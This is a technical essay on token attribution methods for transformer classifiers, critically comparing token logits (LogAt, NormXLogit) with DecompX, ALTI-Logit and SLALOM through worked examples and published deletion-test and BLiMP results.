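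Researchers have used the same idea for images. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token and usually classifies the image from a [CLS] vector. Choi (2023), in *Adversarial Normalization*, argued that each patch's output vector retains image information from its location, which can help to predict the class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied a linear head trained on [CLS] to the final patch vectors. In a model with 12 layers and patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the correct class out of 1,000 had the highest logit at 60.73% of patches. The rate was 71.91% for patches showing the object and 56.24% for those showing its surroundings.

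A head trained only on [CLS] can give meaningful results at other positions, and it favours the patches with the relevant content. But it also predicts the correct class at more than half of the patches that don't show the object.

### A long own part with a small logit

A vector can consist mostly of its own token's part while the context determines the logit. Suppose vectors have two entries, the own part is (0.3, 4.0), the context part is (−1.5, 0.2), and the head's weights for the class "positive" are (1, 0). The own part has a length of about 4.01 and the context part about 1.51, which gives a mixing ratio of

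1.51 / (1.51 + 4.01) ≈ 27%

By this measure, the vector mostly preserves its token. Its logit, however, is

1 × (0.3 − 1.5) + 0 × (4.0 + 0.2) = −1.2

The head does not use the second entry, which holds nearly all of the token's own part. In the first entry, the context part is five times as large as the token's own part and has the opposite sign.

Suppose that in the vector at "good" in "not good", the word itself contributes +0.3 to the logit, and a strong negative component from "not" brings the total to −1.2. This logit correctly describes the phrase as negative and may help someone who wants to know where the model has registered a negative judgement, but it doesn't show how much "good" contributed.

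How easily the context can reverse the sign depends on the angle between the own part and the head's weights. If the context part points directly against the own part's effect on the logit, it outweighs the own part whenever

|cos(oᵢ, w)| < r / (1 − r)

where r is the mixing ratio. If the final vectors had the 18.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for a single attention block, the limit would be 0.23. The own part would have to lie within about 77 degrees of the head's direction, or of its opposite, to be safe from reversal. That sounds generous, but two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value. For a word like "movie", whose vector has no particular connection to the verdict, even a short context part can determine the logit. Words such as "mediocre" are safer, because training gives the model a reason to align their vectors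 with the verdict.

Vilas and colleagues tested how much the logits at image patches depend on context. When they blocked all attention between patches, the share of patches where the correct class had the highest logit fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Blocking attention between the patches and [CLS] made no difference. The class information at each patch therefore came from the other patches.

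Cutting all this attention may make a model fail for other reasons, because it was never trained to work without it. A milder test removed only the patches that show the object. The rate for the remaining patches fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so much of the class information at those patches didn't depend on the object patches. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the head's weights for a class also encode the typical surroundings of that class. By analogy, a film-review classifier might give a high logit to a word that often appears in negative reviews, even if the word expresses no judgement.

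### Vectors that never reach the prediction

The head of a [CLS] classifier receives only the [CLS] vector, so replacing the final vectors at all the words with zeros would not change the prediction. The gradient of the prediction with respect to each of these word vectors is zero.

This causes a problem for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image by weighting a layer's activations with the gradient of the class score. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the documentation for an image-classification toolkit, says that in vision transformers with a class token, the other outputs of the last attention block have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero. It recommends choosing an earlier point in the network, and its example applies Grad-CAM before the last layer's attention. Cheng et al. (2025) describe the other tokens in the last layer as "untrained",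 in contrast to convolutional networks, where pooling passes all positions to the classifier.

In BERT-base, the words affect the prediction through the vectors that layer 11 produces, which [CLS] attends to in layer 12. Layer 12 also updates the vector at "bad" by attention and a feed-forward network, but this update affects only the token logit, so skipping it would not change the prediction.

Two classifiers could therefore make the same prediction on every text but have completely different token logits. If a developer added a step after the last layer that swapped the vectors at "movie" and "bad", the predictions would stay the same, but "movie" would get the token logit of "bad". Trained encoders contain no such step, but whether the final vector at a word resembles what [CLS] received from it depends on the model and must be tested.

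Even a perfect resemblance would leave something out. Suppose that the final [CLS] vector is a weighted sum of the words' own parts, c = Σⱼ aⱼ oⱼ. Ignoring the bias, the model's logit is then

w · c = Σⱼ aⱼ (w · oⱼ)

The token logit gives w · oⱼ but not the weight aⱼ. If "mediocre" has a token logit of 3 and a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.3 to the prediction. If "bad" has a token logit of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.0. LogAt would rank "mediocre" first, although "bad" contributes more than three times as much.

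Vilas and colleagues also found that, in every model they tested, the share of images with the correct class on top at one or more patches was higher than the model's accuracy. So for some images that the model misclassified, the correct class had the highest logit at one or more patches. An explanation of the model's error would have to show what led [CLS] to the wrong class, and the logits at these patches don't show that.

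### Heads that average all positions

Some models classify a text or image from the average of all final vectors instead of from [CLS]. With a linear head, the position logits then average exactly to the model's output:

W( (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ ) + b = (1/n) Σᵢ (W zᵢ + b)

If the vectors at "not", "very" and "good" have logits of 3, 1 and 2 for "negative", the model's logit is their mean, 2. Every position now contributes a third of its logit, so the claim that logits directly reflect contributions is much closer to true.

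However, each contribution comes from a position, and not necessarily from the word at that position. The logit at "good" may be 2 only because attention brought in information from "not". The average of the logits is correct whether each vector represents its own token or a mixture of all of them.

Vilas and colleagues compared seven models, one of which used average pooling. In that model, the correct class had the highest logit at 52.09% of patches, the lowest rate of the seven. The models also differ in size and training data, so pooling may not be the reason. But connecting individual positions directly to the output evidently doesn't guarantee that they identify the class better, perhaps because training requires only their average to be right.

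The equation also fails if a nonlinear function follows the average. If the values at two positions are 3 and −1 and the function is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the model averages them to 1 and computes tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. Applying tanh at each position first and then averaging gives about 0.12.

### BERT's pooling layer

BERT's usual two-stage head is nonlinear because its pooler applies tanh, which maps every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Despite its name, the pooler doesn't average anything.

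Abbasi and colleagues describe the head as "an FFN placed on top of the pre-trained model", where FFN means feed-forward network. This description fits the two-stage head better than a single matrix, but their definition doesn't mention the pooler. If LogAt skipped the pooler, the classification matrix would receive a kind of vector it was never trained on, and its output would have no clear meaning. LogAt therefore makes sense for such a model only if it applies both stages at every position.

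With both stages, the logit no longer splits into the token's own part and a context part. Suppose a pooler unit receives 2 from the word "bad" and 2 from its context. Its output is tanh(4) ≈ 0.999. Removing either part would lower the output to tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, a drop of less than 4%, so the output doesn't show whether the evidence came from the word, the context or both.

The pooler also compresses differences between tokens. An input of 4 to this unit produces almost the same output as an input of 2, although the token's evidence is twice as strong. If many units are close to their limits, small and possibly irrelevant differences can determine how the strongest tokens rank.

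### What the sign of a logit means

Abbasi and colleagues take the sign of a token logit to show whether the token supports or opposes a class. But softmax doesn't change if the same number is added to all logits, because

exp(yₖ + a) / Σₘ exp(yₘ + a) = exp(yₖ) / Σₘ exp(yₘ)

A token with logits of −1 for "negative" and −4 for "positive" has a softmax probability of about 95% for "negative". LogAt would still count it as evidence against "negative", because −1 is below zero. Adding 5 to both logits gives 4 and 1. The probabilities stay the same, but LogAt would now count the token as evidence for "negative".

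Two heads that make identical predictions can also rank the same tokens differently. Let the head's weights be (1, 0) for "negative" and (−1, 0) for "positive", and let two tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their logits for "negative" are 2 and 1. Adding (0, 1) to both rows of weights leaves every probability the same, because it changes both logits of a vector by the same amount. But the tokens' logits for "negative" become 2 and 4, so the second token now ranks first.

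The difference between two classes' logits doesn't have this problem. In the example, the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive" is 4 for the first token and 2 for the second, both before and after the change. In a two-class task, this difference equals the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

For film reviews, the sign of a token's logit is probably a fairly reliable guide to which class the token favours. With two classes and the usual training loss, the gradients for the two rows of weights are exact opposites, so each training step moves the rows in opposite directions. Their sum therefore stays close to its small random starting value, and a vector's two logits are roughly equal in size and opposite in sign. The sign is harder to interpret in MNLI, which has three classes. A token with logits of 1 for "entailment", 3 for "neutral" and −4 for "contradiction"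 has a positive logit for "entailment" but favours "neutral".

Subtracting one class's logit from another's doesn't remove information about the class that is shared across all positions, so the difference can clearly favour "negative" even at a token like "the".

For tasks with a numerical output, such as rating how similar two sentences are, Abbasi and colleagues use a different score:

LogAt(i) = | Head(zᵢ) − Head(z₍CLS₎) |

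NormXLogit multiplies the distance between the token's output and the model's prediction by the length of the token's embedding. Since it treats longer embeddings as a sign of importance, it must treat larger distances the same way. That is hard to reconcile with the NormXLogit paper's argument that [CLS] comes to resemble the most important tokens. If the model predicts a similarity of 4, a token whose vector also gives 4 has a distance of 0 and therefore a score of 0, while a token whose vector gives 1 has a distance of 3 and scores higher. Good results on such a task therefore wouldn't support the paper's argument.

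### DecompX: following each token to [CLS]

DecompX avoids the missing connection to the prediction by splitting the [CLS] vector itself. At every position i and in every layer, it stores one vector for each input token k. These pieces add up to the model's actual vector:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

At the start, the vector at "movie" has only one piece, which comes from "movie". Modarressi and colleagues then send the pieces through each layer as follows:

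1. In the attention block, position i collects the pieces from all positions, using the model's actual attention weights. Pieces from the same input token are added together, wherever they come from. If "bad" has already influenced the vector at "even", the part of that vector that comes from "bad" remains assigned to "bad".
2. The residual connection adds the pieces that were already at position i, each to the piece from the same token.
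3. Layer normalization acts on each piece as in the exact decomposition of a single attention block.
4. The feed-forward network multiplies each piece by its first weight matrix. At the activation function, DecompX scales all the pieces in a unit by the same factor, the unit's actual output divided by its input. It then applies the second weight matrix.
5. The second residual connection and normalization work in the same way as before.

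After the last layer, DecompX sends the pieces at [CLS] through the pooler and the classification matrix, again using a common factor at the nonlinear function. The result for class c is

y_c = Σₖ y_c←ₖ

with one signed term per input token. The terms add up to the model's real logit.

The phrase "not good" shows how this differs from a token logit. Suppose that before the last layer, the vector at "good" has a component of −1.2 in the direction for "positive", with 0.3 from "good" and −1.5 from "not". Suppose also that [CLS] receives half of this vector and nothing afterwards changes it. DecompX would assign 0.15 to "good" and −0.75 to "not". LogAt applied to the vector at "good" would assign the full −1.2 to "good".

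DecompX requires a lot of memory. A text of 512 tokens has 512 vectors per layer, but DecompX stores 512 pieces for each vector, or 262,144 vectors. At 768 four-byte entries per vector, these take up about 0.8 gigabytes, and four times as much inside the feed-forward network.

The biases need a rule of their own, because they don't come from any token. Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias b between the pieces according to

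ωₖ = |b · zₖ| / Σⱼ |b · zⱼ|

where the zₖ are the pieces just before the bias is added. If two pieces have products of 3 and −1 with the bias, they receive 75% and 25% of it. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible. In their tests, leaving the biases out made only a slight difference to how well DecompX identified important tokens. But without them, the terms no longer added up to the logit, and special tokens such as [SEP] got disproportionately large scores in one example. Including the biases also changed which tokens counted as positive or negative in that example, although the order of importance stayed the same. So the signs in DecompX depend partly on a convention too. Its terms for a single class also share the problem with softmax, which again disappears if one takes the difference between two classes.

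The approximation at the activation function has more serious consequences. BERT usually uses GELU, which multiplies an input U by Φ(U), the probability that a standard normal variable is below U. DecompX therefore multiplies each token's part of U by the same factor, Φ(U), which is between 0 and 1. Suppose "good" contributes 3 to a unit's input and "not" contributes −6. The total is −3, and the unit's output is about −0.004. DecompX assigns about 0.004 to "good" and −0.008 to "not".

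These terms add up correctly, but they don't show the full effect of "not". Without "not", the unit would have received 3 and returned about 3.0. The word removed almost all of that output, yet its term is close to zero. This kind of sum can't fully represent the effect because the total doesn't include the output that "not" prevented. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that a different factor for each piece might capture more of the nonlinearity, but say that this would need a more thorough justification.

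Like the decomposition of a single block, DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed. If "not" causes [CLS] to attend more to "good", DecompX assigns the additional contribution to "good". Its terms therefore don't predict the effect of removing a token, although they do better than token logits in deletion tests on BERT.

### Splitting logits in decoders

Models that predict the next word allow a similar decomposition. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) starts from the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. Residual connections make this vector a sum of the input vector and the outputs of all attention blocks and feed-forward networks. Multiplying each part by the output weights for a word shows how much that part raised or lowered the word's logit. The paper also divides each attention block's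 output by position, which gives a logit update for each position in each layer.

The simplest way to turn these updates into token scores is to add up all the updates from the same position. Ferrando and colleagues call this the Logit explanation. They state that it assumes each position "preserves its token identity throughout the layers", which Abbasi and colleagues also assume about the last layer. Ferrando and colleagues reject this assumption for intermediate layers because the vectors there mix several input tokens.

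Their alternative, ALTI-Logit, uses ALTI to estimate how much of each vector comes from each input token and divides the updates accordingly. In their example, one position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and another adds 4. If the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the other, its share is

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

The Logit explanation would instead assign the full 10 and 4 to the tokens at those two positions.

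Ferrando and colleagues compared both versions on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word the model should rely on, such as the subject when choosing between "has" and "have". They scored each token by its effect on the difference between the two verb forms' logits, which also avoids the problem with softmax. The two versions did about equally well overall, and both did better than methods based on gradients or on removing words. ALTI-Logit was better when the relevant word was far from the prediction, especially in tests of subject-verb agreement.

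The assumption that positions keep their tokens' identity can therefore be wrong and still do little harm, at least over short distances. This gives LogAt only limited support, because even the simple Logit explanation measures what each position added to the vector that produces the prediction, while LogAt measures the logit of a different vector. Both of Ferrando and colleagues' versions keep the feed-forward updates as separate terms, so their token scores don't add up to the whole logit.

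### Why one number per token is not enough

Suppose a method gave every token a perfect score. We might hope to predict the model's output for any selection of words by adding up their scores. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, show that this isn't possible in general for transformers. An additive model has the form

F(t) = b + Σᵢ w(tᵢ)

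where F is the log odds of two classes, t is the text, b is a constant, and w gives each token a fixed weight.

The proof that transformers generally cannot represent additive models uses texts that repeat a single token. In an additive model, each additional "bad" adds the same amount to the log odds. In a transformer, attention takes an average with weights that sum to 1, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many there are. The output is therefore the same for "bad", "bad bad" and "bad bad bad". The argument extends to any number of layers and to weights that depend on the token's position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

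The proof leaves out position vectors, which would let a real model tell these texts apart. BERT's special tokens also make a difference. If [CLS] gave equal attention to itself, to [SEP] and to every "bad", the share of its attention on "bad" would be one third with one "bad", one half with two and three fifths with three. The feed-forward networks would have to convert these shrinking steps into equal ones for every combination of words. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of a reasonable size can't do this, but that is a weaker claim than the theorem.

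They therefore also tested unmodified models. They generated texts from ten words with known weights, so that the true log odds were exactly additive, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. The models' outputs stayed almost constant however many times the word "perfect" was repeated, and adding layers didn't help. A simple network without attention learned the relationship well. They also applied SHAP, which estimates a token's average effect across many combinations of the other tokens. Each "perfect" had a true weight of 1.5, but its SHAP scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

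Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

The value is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance determines its weight when other tokens are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. A token logit resembles the value because it shows how the head responds to a vector. The importance corresponds to aⱼ, the weight [CLS] gives a word, and LogAt has no counterpart to it. Multiplying by the norm of the embedding, as NormXLogit does, may partly make up for this if [CLS] gives more weight to rare words.

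In SLALOM, support for a class and the effect of removal can have opposite signs. The formula implies that removing token i lowers the output by

αᵢ (vᵢ − F) / (1 − αᵢ)

Suppose a text contains only "mediocre" and "bad", with equal importance and values of 3 and 5 for "negative". The output is their average, 4. Removing "mediocre" raises it to 5, although "mediocre" is evidence for "negative". A positive score for "mediocre" would correctly reflect its value but wrongly suggest that removing it lowers the output.

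Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used different methods to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best method with one score per token. This version of SLALOM had been fitted to the model's outputs for similar texts with tokens removed, but so had some of the competing methods.

Two numbers per token are still not enough for negation, because SLALOM's output always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. SLALOM gives "not" only one value, which would have to be negative for "not good" to be negative when "good" is positive, and positive for "not bad" to be positive when "bad" is negative. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases, and the same limit applies to any method that gives a word the same scores in every text. Token logits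 can at least change with context, since the vector at "good" is different after "not".

A single score per token can still be enough to rank the tokens in a text. In a test that used only the ranking, SHAP did as well as a version of SLALOM that combined value and importance into one score.

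## Tests of token logits by deletion and by grammatical evidence

Token logits could rank a text's tokens usefully even though they aren't terms in the model's output. In deletion tests on BERT, they rank tokens much better than chance, and on two of three classification tasks they do better than Integrated Gradients, a standard gradient-based method. DecompX does better still on all three. A separate test on grammatical agreement suggests that the vector at a word keeps some of the word's grammatical features, but it doesn't show what the word contributed to a prediction.

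### Measuring the fall in confidence

Abbasi and colleagues sort the tokens of each text by score, mask the top K%, and record how far the model's probability for its original prediction falls. The average over m texts is

AOPC(K%) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ f(Xᵢ) − f(Xᵢ \ K) ]

Here f is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text, and Xᵢ \ K is the text with its top K% masked. Abbasi and colleagues call this measure AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", in their preprint and a confidence drop in their published paper. Each figure they report is an average over several values of K, up to 90%.

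Suppose the model gives the review of the mediocre film a probability of 0.95 for "negative", and a method ranks "mediocre" first, "bad" second and "movie" third. Masking the top token, the top two and all three lowers the probability to 0.93, 0.40 and 0.35. These are falls of 0.02, 0.55 and 0.60, which average 0.39. A second method picks the same three tokens but ranks "movie" ahead of "bad". Masking its top two tokens leaves the probability at 0.93, so the falls are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.60, which average 0.21.

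AOPC depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. Doubling every score, or adding 100 to each, would not change the result. The test can therefore show that "bad" belongs near the top of the list, but not that its score has the right size or sign.

### Multiplying by the length of the embedding

With eᵢ for the input embedding of token i, the full NormXLogit score is

NormXLogit(i) = ‖eᵢ‖ × LogAt(i)

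The idea that the length of an embedding, ‖eᵢ‖, indicates importance goes back to Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*. They studied skip-gram, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and found that the squared length of the vector encodes the word's information gain:

KL(w) = Σᵥ p(v | w) log [ p(v | w) / p(v) ]

Here p(v) is the overall frequency of a word v, and p(v | w) is its frequency near the word w. A word such as "the" occurs near almost every other word, so it hardly changes which neighbours we expect, and its gain is close to zero. If a word ruled out neighbours that together make up half of the overall frequency, and made the rest twice as likely, its gain would be one bit. Oyama and colleagues extend the theory to language models and other networks that end in a softmax.

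Abbasi and colleagues also argue that longer vectors contribute more when attention adds them up. But BERT normalizes its input vectors before the first layer, which removes most of the differences in length.

Multiplying logits by embedding lengths also makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary constant. Suppose "mediocre" has an embedding of length 1.5 and a logit of 3, and "bad" has a length of 1.2 and a logit of 4. The products are 4.5 and 4.8, so "bad" ranks first. Adding 5 to all the head's logits doesn't change any probability or the LogAt ranking, but the products become 12 and 10.8, so "mediocre" now ranks first.

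When context gives all positions similar logits, embedding length mostly determines how NormXLogit ranks the tokens. For example, the token logits might lie between 2.8 and 3.2 while the embeddings vary in length from 1.0 to 1.5. The ranking then largely reflects how rare or informative the tokens are in general.

The results of other methods also depend on which output they explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares gradient-based rankings of prompt tokens for a single generated token, using its logit, its log-probability and its probability. The rank correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

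### Results on three classification tasks

Abbasi and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on SST-2 (film reviews), MNLI, and QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). For BERT-base, the average falls in probability were as follows:

| Ranking | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.304 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
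| LogAt | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.394 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 |

A random ranking already produces large falls, because at high values of K it masks most of the important words too. LogAt clearly improves on it in all three tasks, so the differences between token logits, however small, must contain information about which tokens matter. This was in doubt because the head gives the right class at most positions of a film review, which could have meant that token logits reflect only the sentence as a whole. If the differences were just noise, LogAt would do no better than chance.

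The comparison with Integrated Gradients is more mixed. LogAt matches it on film reviews and does somewhat better on QNLI and much better on MNLI.

DecompX follows each token's share to the [CLS] vector before applying the head, but LogAt does not, so the gap between them roughly indicates how much LogAt loses by using the wrong vector. LogAt covers about 92% of the distance from the random ranking to DecompX on MNLI, 65% on QNLI and only 36% on film reviews. Film reviews are also the task where we have the clearest evidence that the class spreads to all positions, though the three percentages alone don't show that this spread causes the larger gap.

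Multiplying by the embedding length helps considerably on film reviews, slightly on QNLI, and not at all on MNLI. The length alone also beats the random ranking on every task, although it doesn't depend on the prediction. The embedding of "mediocre" has the same length whether the model classifies the review as negative or positive. A method can therefore beat chance in this test without explaining anything about the particular prediction.

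Abbasi and colleagues also measured how often the model still chose the correct class after masking, where lower accuracy means a better ranking. In the published version, LogAt did better than Integrated Gradients on MNLI (0.324 against 0.393) and QNLI (0.563 against 0.609), and slightly worse on film reviews. In the preprint, it did worse on all three. From the preprint to the published version, the accuracies for BERT fell by about 0.1 for every other method and by 0.12 to 0.22 for LogAt. The published accuracies fit the falls in probability better, so they are probably a correction.

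On DeBERTa, LogAt beats Integrated Gradients on film reviews and QNLI but not on MNLI. On Llama 2, a decoder, LogAt beats all the gradient-based methods on all three tasks, but those methods are a weak baseline, since on film reviews they do worse than a random ranking. A decoder also usually classifies a text from the vector at its last token. The token logit at that position is the model's own logit, so a final full stop would get a high score whenever the model is confident.

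The tests on Llama 2 don't include DecompX, which is designed for models like BERT. *DePass* (2025) describes a similar method for language models, in which the terms for the input tokens also add up to the logit. Comparing LogAt with these terms would show how much it loses on a decoder.

### Keeping only the top-ranked tokens

The same rankings look much weaker in the reverse test, which Abbasi and colleagues call sufficiency. They keep the top K% of tokens and mask the rest. A good ranking should produce a small fall in probability.

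| Ranking (BERT-base, lower is better) | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.241 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.165 | 0.221 | 0.163 |
| LogAt | 0.189 | 0.373 | 0.268 |
| NormXLogit | 0.171 | 0.381 | 0.265 |
| DecompX | 0.064 | 0.157 | 0.109 |

On MNLI, keeping the tokens that LogAt ranks highest preserves the prediction slightly less well than keeping random ones. On QNLI, the two are almost equal. The random figures in the two tables should differ only by chance, because a random order is still random when reversed. They differ by at most 0.004, while LogAt is 0.011 worse than random on MNLI. That gap may be more than chance, but the main result is that LogAt has no advantage over random selection.

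Abbasi and colleagues say this happens because transformers often use tokens together with their context. On this account, NormXLogit finds tokens that are necessary for the prediction but cannot support it without the surrounding words. The explanation is reasonable, but DecompX and Integrated Gradients face the same problem and do well in both tests.

Another possibility is that LogAt puts many tokens from the same sentence at the top. MNLI and QNLI both require the model to compare two texts. Suppose a ranking listed all the words of the second sentence before any word of the first. Masking the top half would remove one side of the comparison and keeping only the top half would remove the other, so the prediction would collapse in both tests. The ranking would look excellent in the first test and poor in the second, without identifying the words that decide the comparison. Counting how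 many top-ranked tokens come from each sentence would show whether this happens.

On film reviews, where each input is a single text, LogAt beats the random ranking in both tests. This is better evidence that LogAt finds words that matter to the model's prediction, although DecompX does much better.

### Similarity ratings

For STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. There is no predicted class, so Abbasi and colleagues instead mask the top-ranked tokens and calculate the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones. A lower correlation means that the top-ranked tokens include more of the ones the model needs.

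| Ranking (lower is better) | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.457 | 0.430 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.358 | 0.214 |
| DecompX | 0.336 | not tested |
| Embedding length alone | 0.321 | 0.199 |
| LogAt | 0.313 | 0.423 |
| NormXLogit | 0.281 | 0.320 |

On BERT, this is the only task where LogAt beats DecompX, but DecompX ran without its last step. Abbasi and colleagues say that this setup has no classification head, and they ranked tokens by the lengths of DecompX's pieces in the final layer. The model still has a head that turns the [CLS] vector into a rating, and LogAt uses it. DecompX could presumably use the same head to get one signed term per token, so the comparison probably understates how well it can perform.

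On DeBERTa, LogAt is barely better than a random ranking, and embedding length alone is the best method in the table. Abbasi and colleagues think embedding length works well because of the dataset, in which sentence pairs are short and often begin alike, and the words that determine the rating tend to be rarer ones near the end.

For regression, LogAt gives the highest scores to tokens whose output is furthest from the model's rating, which conflicts with the argument that the most important tokens resemble [CLS]. Ranking tokens from the smallest distance to the largest would remove the conflict, but neither version of the paper mentions doing this.

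The results suggest that the largest products came first. Multiplying by the embedding length improves the result from 0.313 to 0.281 on BERT and from 0.423 to 0.320 on DeBERTa, as would be expected if high values of both factors count as important. Putting the smallest products first would favour words with short embeddings, such as "the", and it would be surprising if that helped on a task where long embeddings are such a good guide.

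If so, the BERT result is evidence against the rationale for the method. Masking the tokens whose outputs were furthest from the model's rating did more damage than masking random ones. A word that makes two otherwise similar sentences differ might well produce an output far from the rating, but then important tokens would tend to be those that resemble [CLS] less.

The correlation is also an imprecise measure of how individual predictions change. If masking lowered every rating by one point, all the predictions would change, but the correlation would stay the same.

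### The word that decides agreement

Deletion tests have no correct answer to compare a ranking with, so Abbasi and colleagues also used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. In "The sister of doctors writes", for example, the verb has to be "writes", not "write", because of "sister". They call the deciding word the evidence. They tested five types of pairs, covering agreement between verbs and subjects, between determiners and nouns, and between words such as "itself" and what they refer to.

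They replaced the target word with [MASK] and fine-tuned RoBERTa to prefer the correct form to the incorrect one. They then applied the word-predicting head to the vector at every position in every layer and recorded the score for the correct word. They compared these scores with those from Value Zeroing, which measures mixing by setting one token's value vector in the attention block to zero, and from single-layer versions of GlobEnc and ALTI.

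Two measures show how well the scores pick out the evidence. Suppose a method gives the five positions of "The sister of doctors [MASK]" the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The dot product adds up the scores of the evidence, which here is only "sister", so it equals 0.3. Average precision uses only the ranking:

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Rₖ is the share of the evidence words that appear among the top k tokens, and Pₖ is the share of the top k tokens that are evidence words. When there is only one evidence word, the average precision is 1 divided by that word's rank. "Sister" ranks second, so the average precision is 0.5.

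NormXLogit picks out the evidence better than the three other methods in almost all layers, as measured by the dot product. In higher layers, the scores for the correct word match the evidence better and the scores for the incorrect word match it less. Abbasi and colleagues explain that vectors contain more context after each layer, and that mixing in more of the evidence leads to the correct word.

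This explanation is hard to reconcile with their argument for token logits. If context mixing produces the good scores, the preservation of each token's vector can't fully explain them.

The pattern could also arise if the evidence contributed nothing to the prediction. Suppose one direction in the final vectors encodes grammatical number, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the head's weights for verbs respond to it. At "sister", the logit would be +1 for "writes" and −1 for "write", and at "doctors" the signs would be reversed. The logit for the correct verb would then be higher at "sister", and the logit for the incorrect verb would be higher at "doctors", even if [MASK] had never attended to either noun. The contrast could grow with depth simply because later vectors are closer to the form that the head was trained to use.

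Abbasi and colleagues found that the logit for "plural" at each position picked out the evidence better than all other methods in the experiment, even though "plural" is not a candidate for the masked position. At layer 7, its dot product was 0.28 and its average precision was 0.50, about what a method would score by ranking a single evidence word second every time. The embedding length alone scored 0.14 and 0.35. The logits for two randomly chosen words did much worse than the logit for "plural".

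Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to their choice of sentences, which all concern number agreement. They suggest that the vector at the evidence becomes more similar to the word "plural" as it passes through the layers. On that account, the head responds to a grammatical feature at the position rather than measuring how much the position contributed to "writes", since the model doesn't predict "plural".

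It is unclear what the logit for "plural" detects. If it simply marked plural nouns, it would favour "doctors" over "sister". The correct form is singular in all five of the paper's example sentences, so the logit may respond to words whose number matters for agreement, whether singular or plural.

The result offers limited support for token identity. If information about agreement had spread evenly over the sentence, no logit could pick out the evidence, so some of that information must remain concentrated at the right position. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that grammatical features are much easier to recover from BERT's final vectors than the word itself. But knowing that a vector belongs to a singular noun is far from knowing that the noun is "sister".

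One could test contribution by changing "sister" to "sisters" and checking whether the model's preference at [MASK] changes as the scores suggest. BLiMP itself only shows which word should determine the verb form. A model may choose the correct form for another reason, and a method that correctly identified that reason would then get a low score when evaluated against BLiMP.

### What the deletion scores can't settle

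Masked texts are unusual inputs for a classifier. BERT's initial training replaced about 12% of the tokens with [MASK], while these tests mask up to 90%. The probability may therefore fall partly because the text is unusual. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, list this among the main criticisms of such tests. The random ranking partly controls for this because it masks the same number of tokens, so the difference from the random ranking is more informative than the absolute fall. However, two rankings may leave texts that are unusual in different ways.

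AOPC also depends on how a model uses its input. Edin and colleagues show this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The best possible ranking for both orders the inputs from largest weight to smallest. As the inputs are removed in that order, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90, only because it relies more on a single input.

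Redundant words lower the best possible score further. In another of their examples, the output is

0.7 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ or x₄)

When "or" joins x₁ and x₂, removing x₁ has no effect as long as x₂ remains, just as masking "mediocre" may have little effect as long as "bad" remains. Even a perfect ranking therefore reaches only 0.60. If "and" replaces "or", removing one input of a pair is enough to change the output, and the best ranking reaches 0.925.

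Edin and colleagues found large differences in trained models as well. On the same short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. They therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can reach:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

They try every possible order for short texts and, for longer ones, use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

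Rescaling often changed which model came out ahead but rarely changed the order of methods within one model. Comparisons within a column of the BERT tables are therefore reasonably safe, but comparisons between columns or between models are not. LogAt scores 0.566 on MNLI and 0.364 on film reviews, but this doesn't mean it explains the MNLI model better. A fairer comparison uses the share of the gap between the random ranking's score and DecompX's score that a method closes, although DecompX may itself be far from the best possible ranking.

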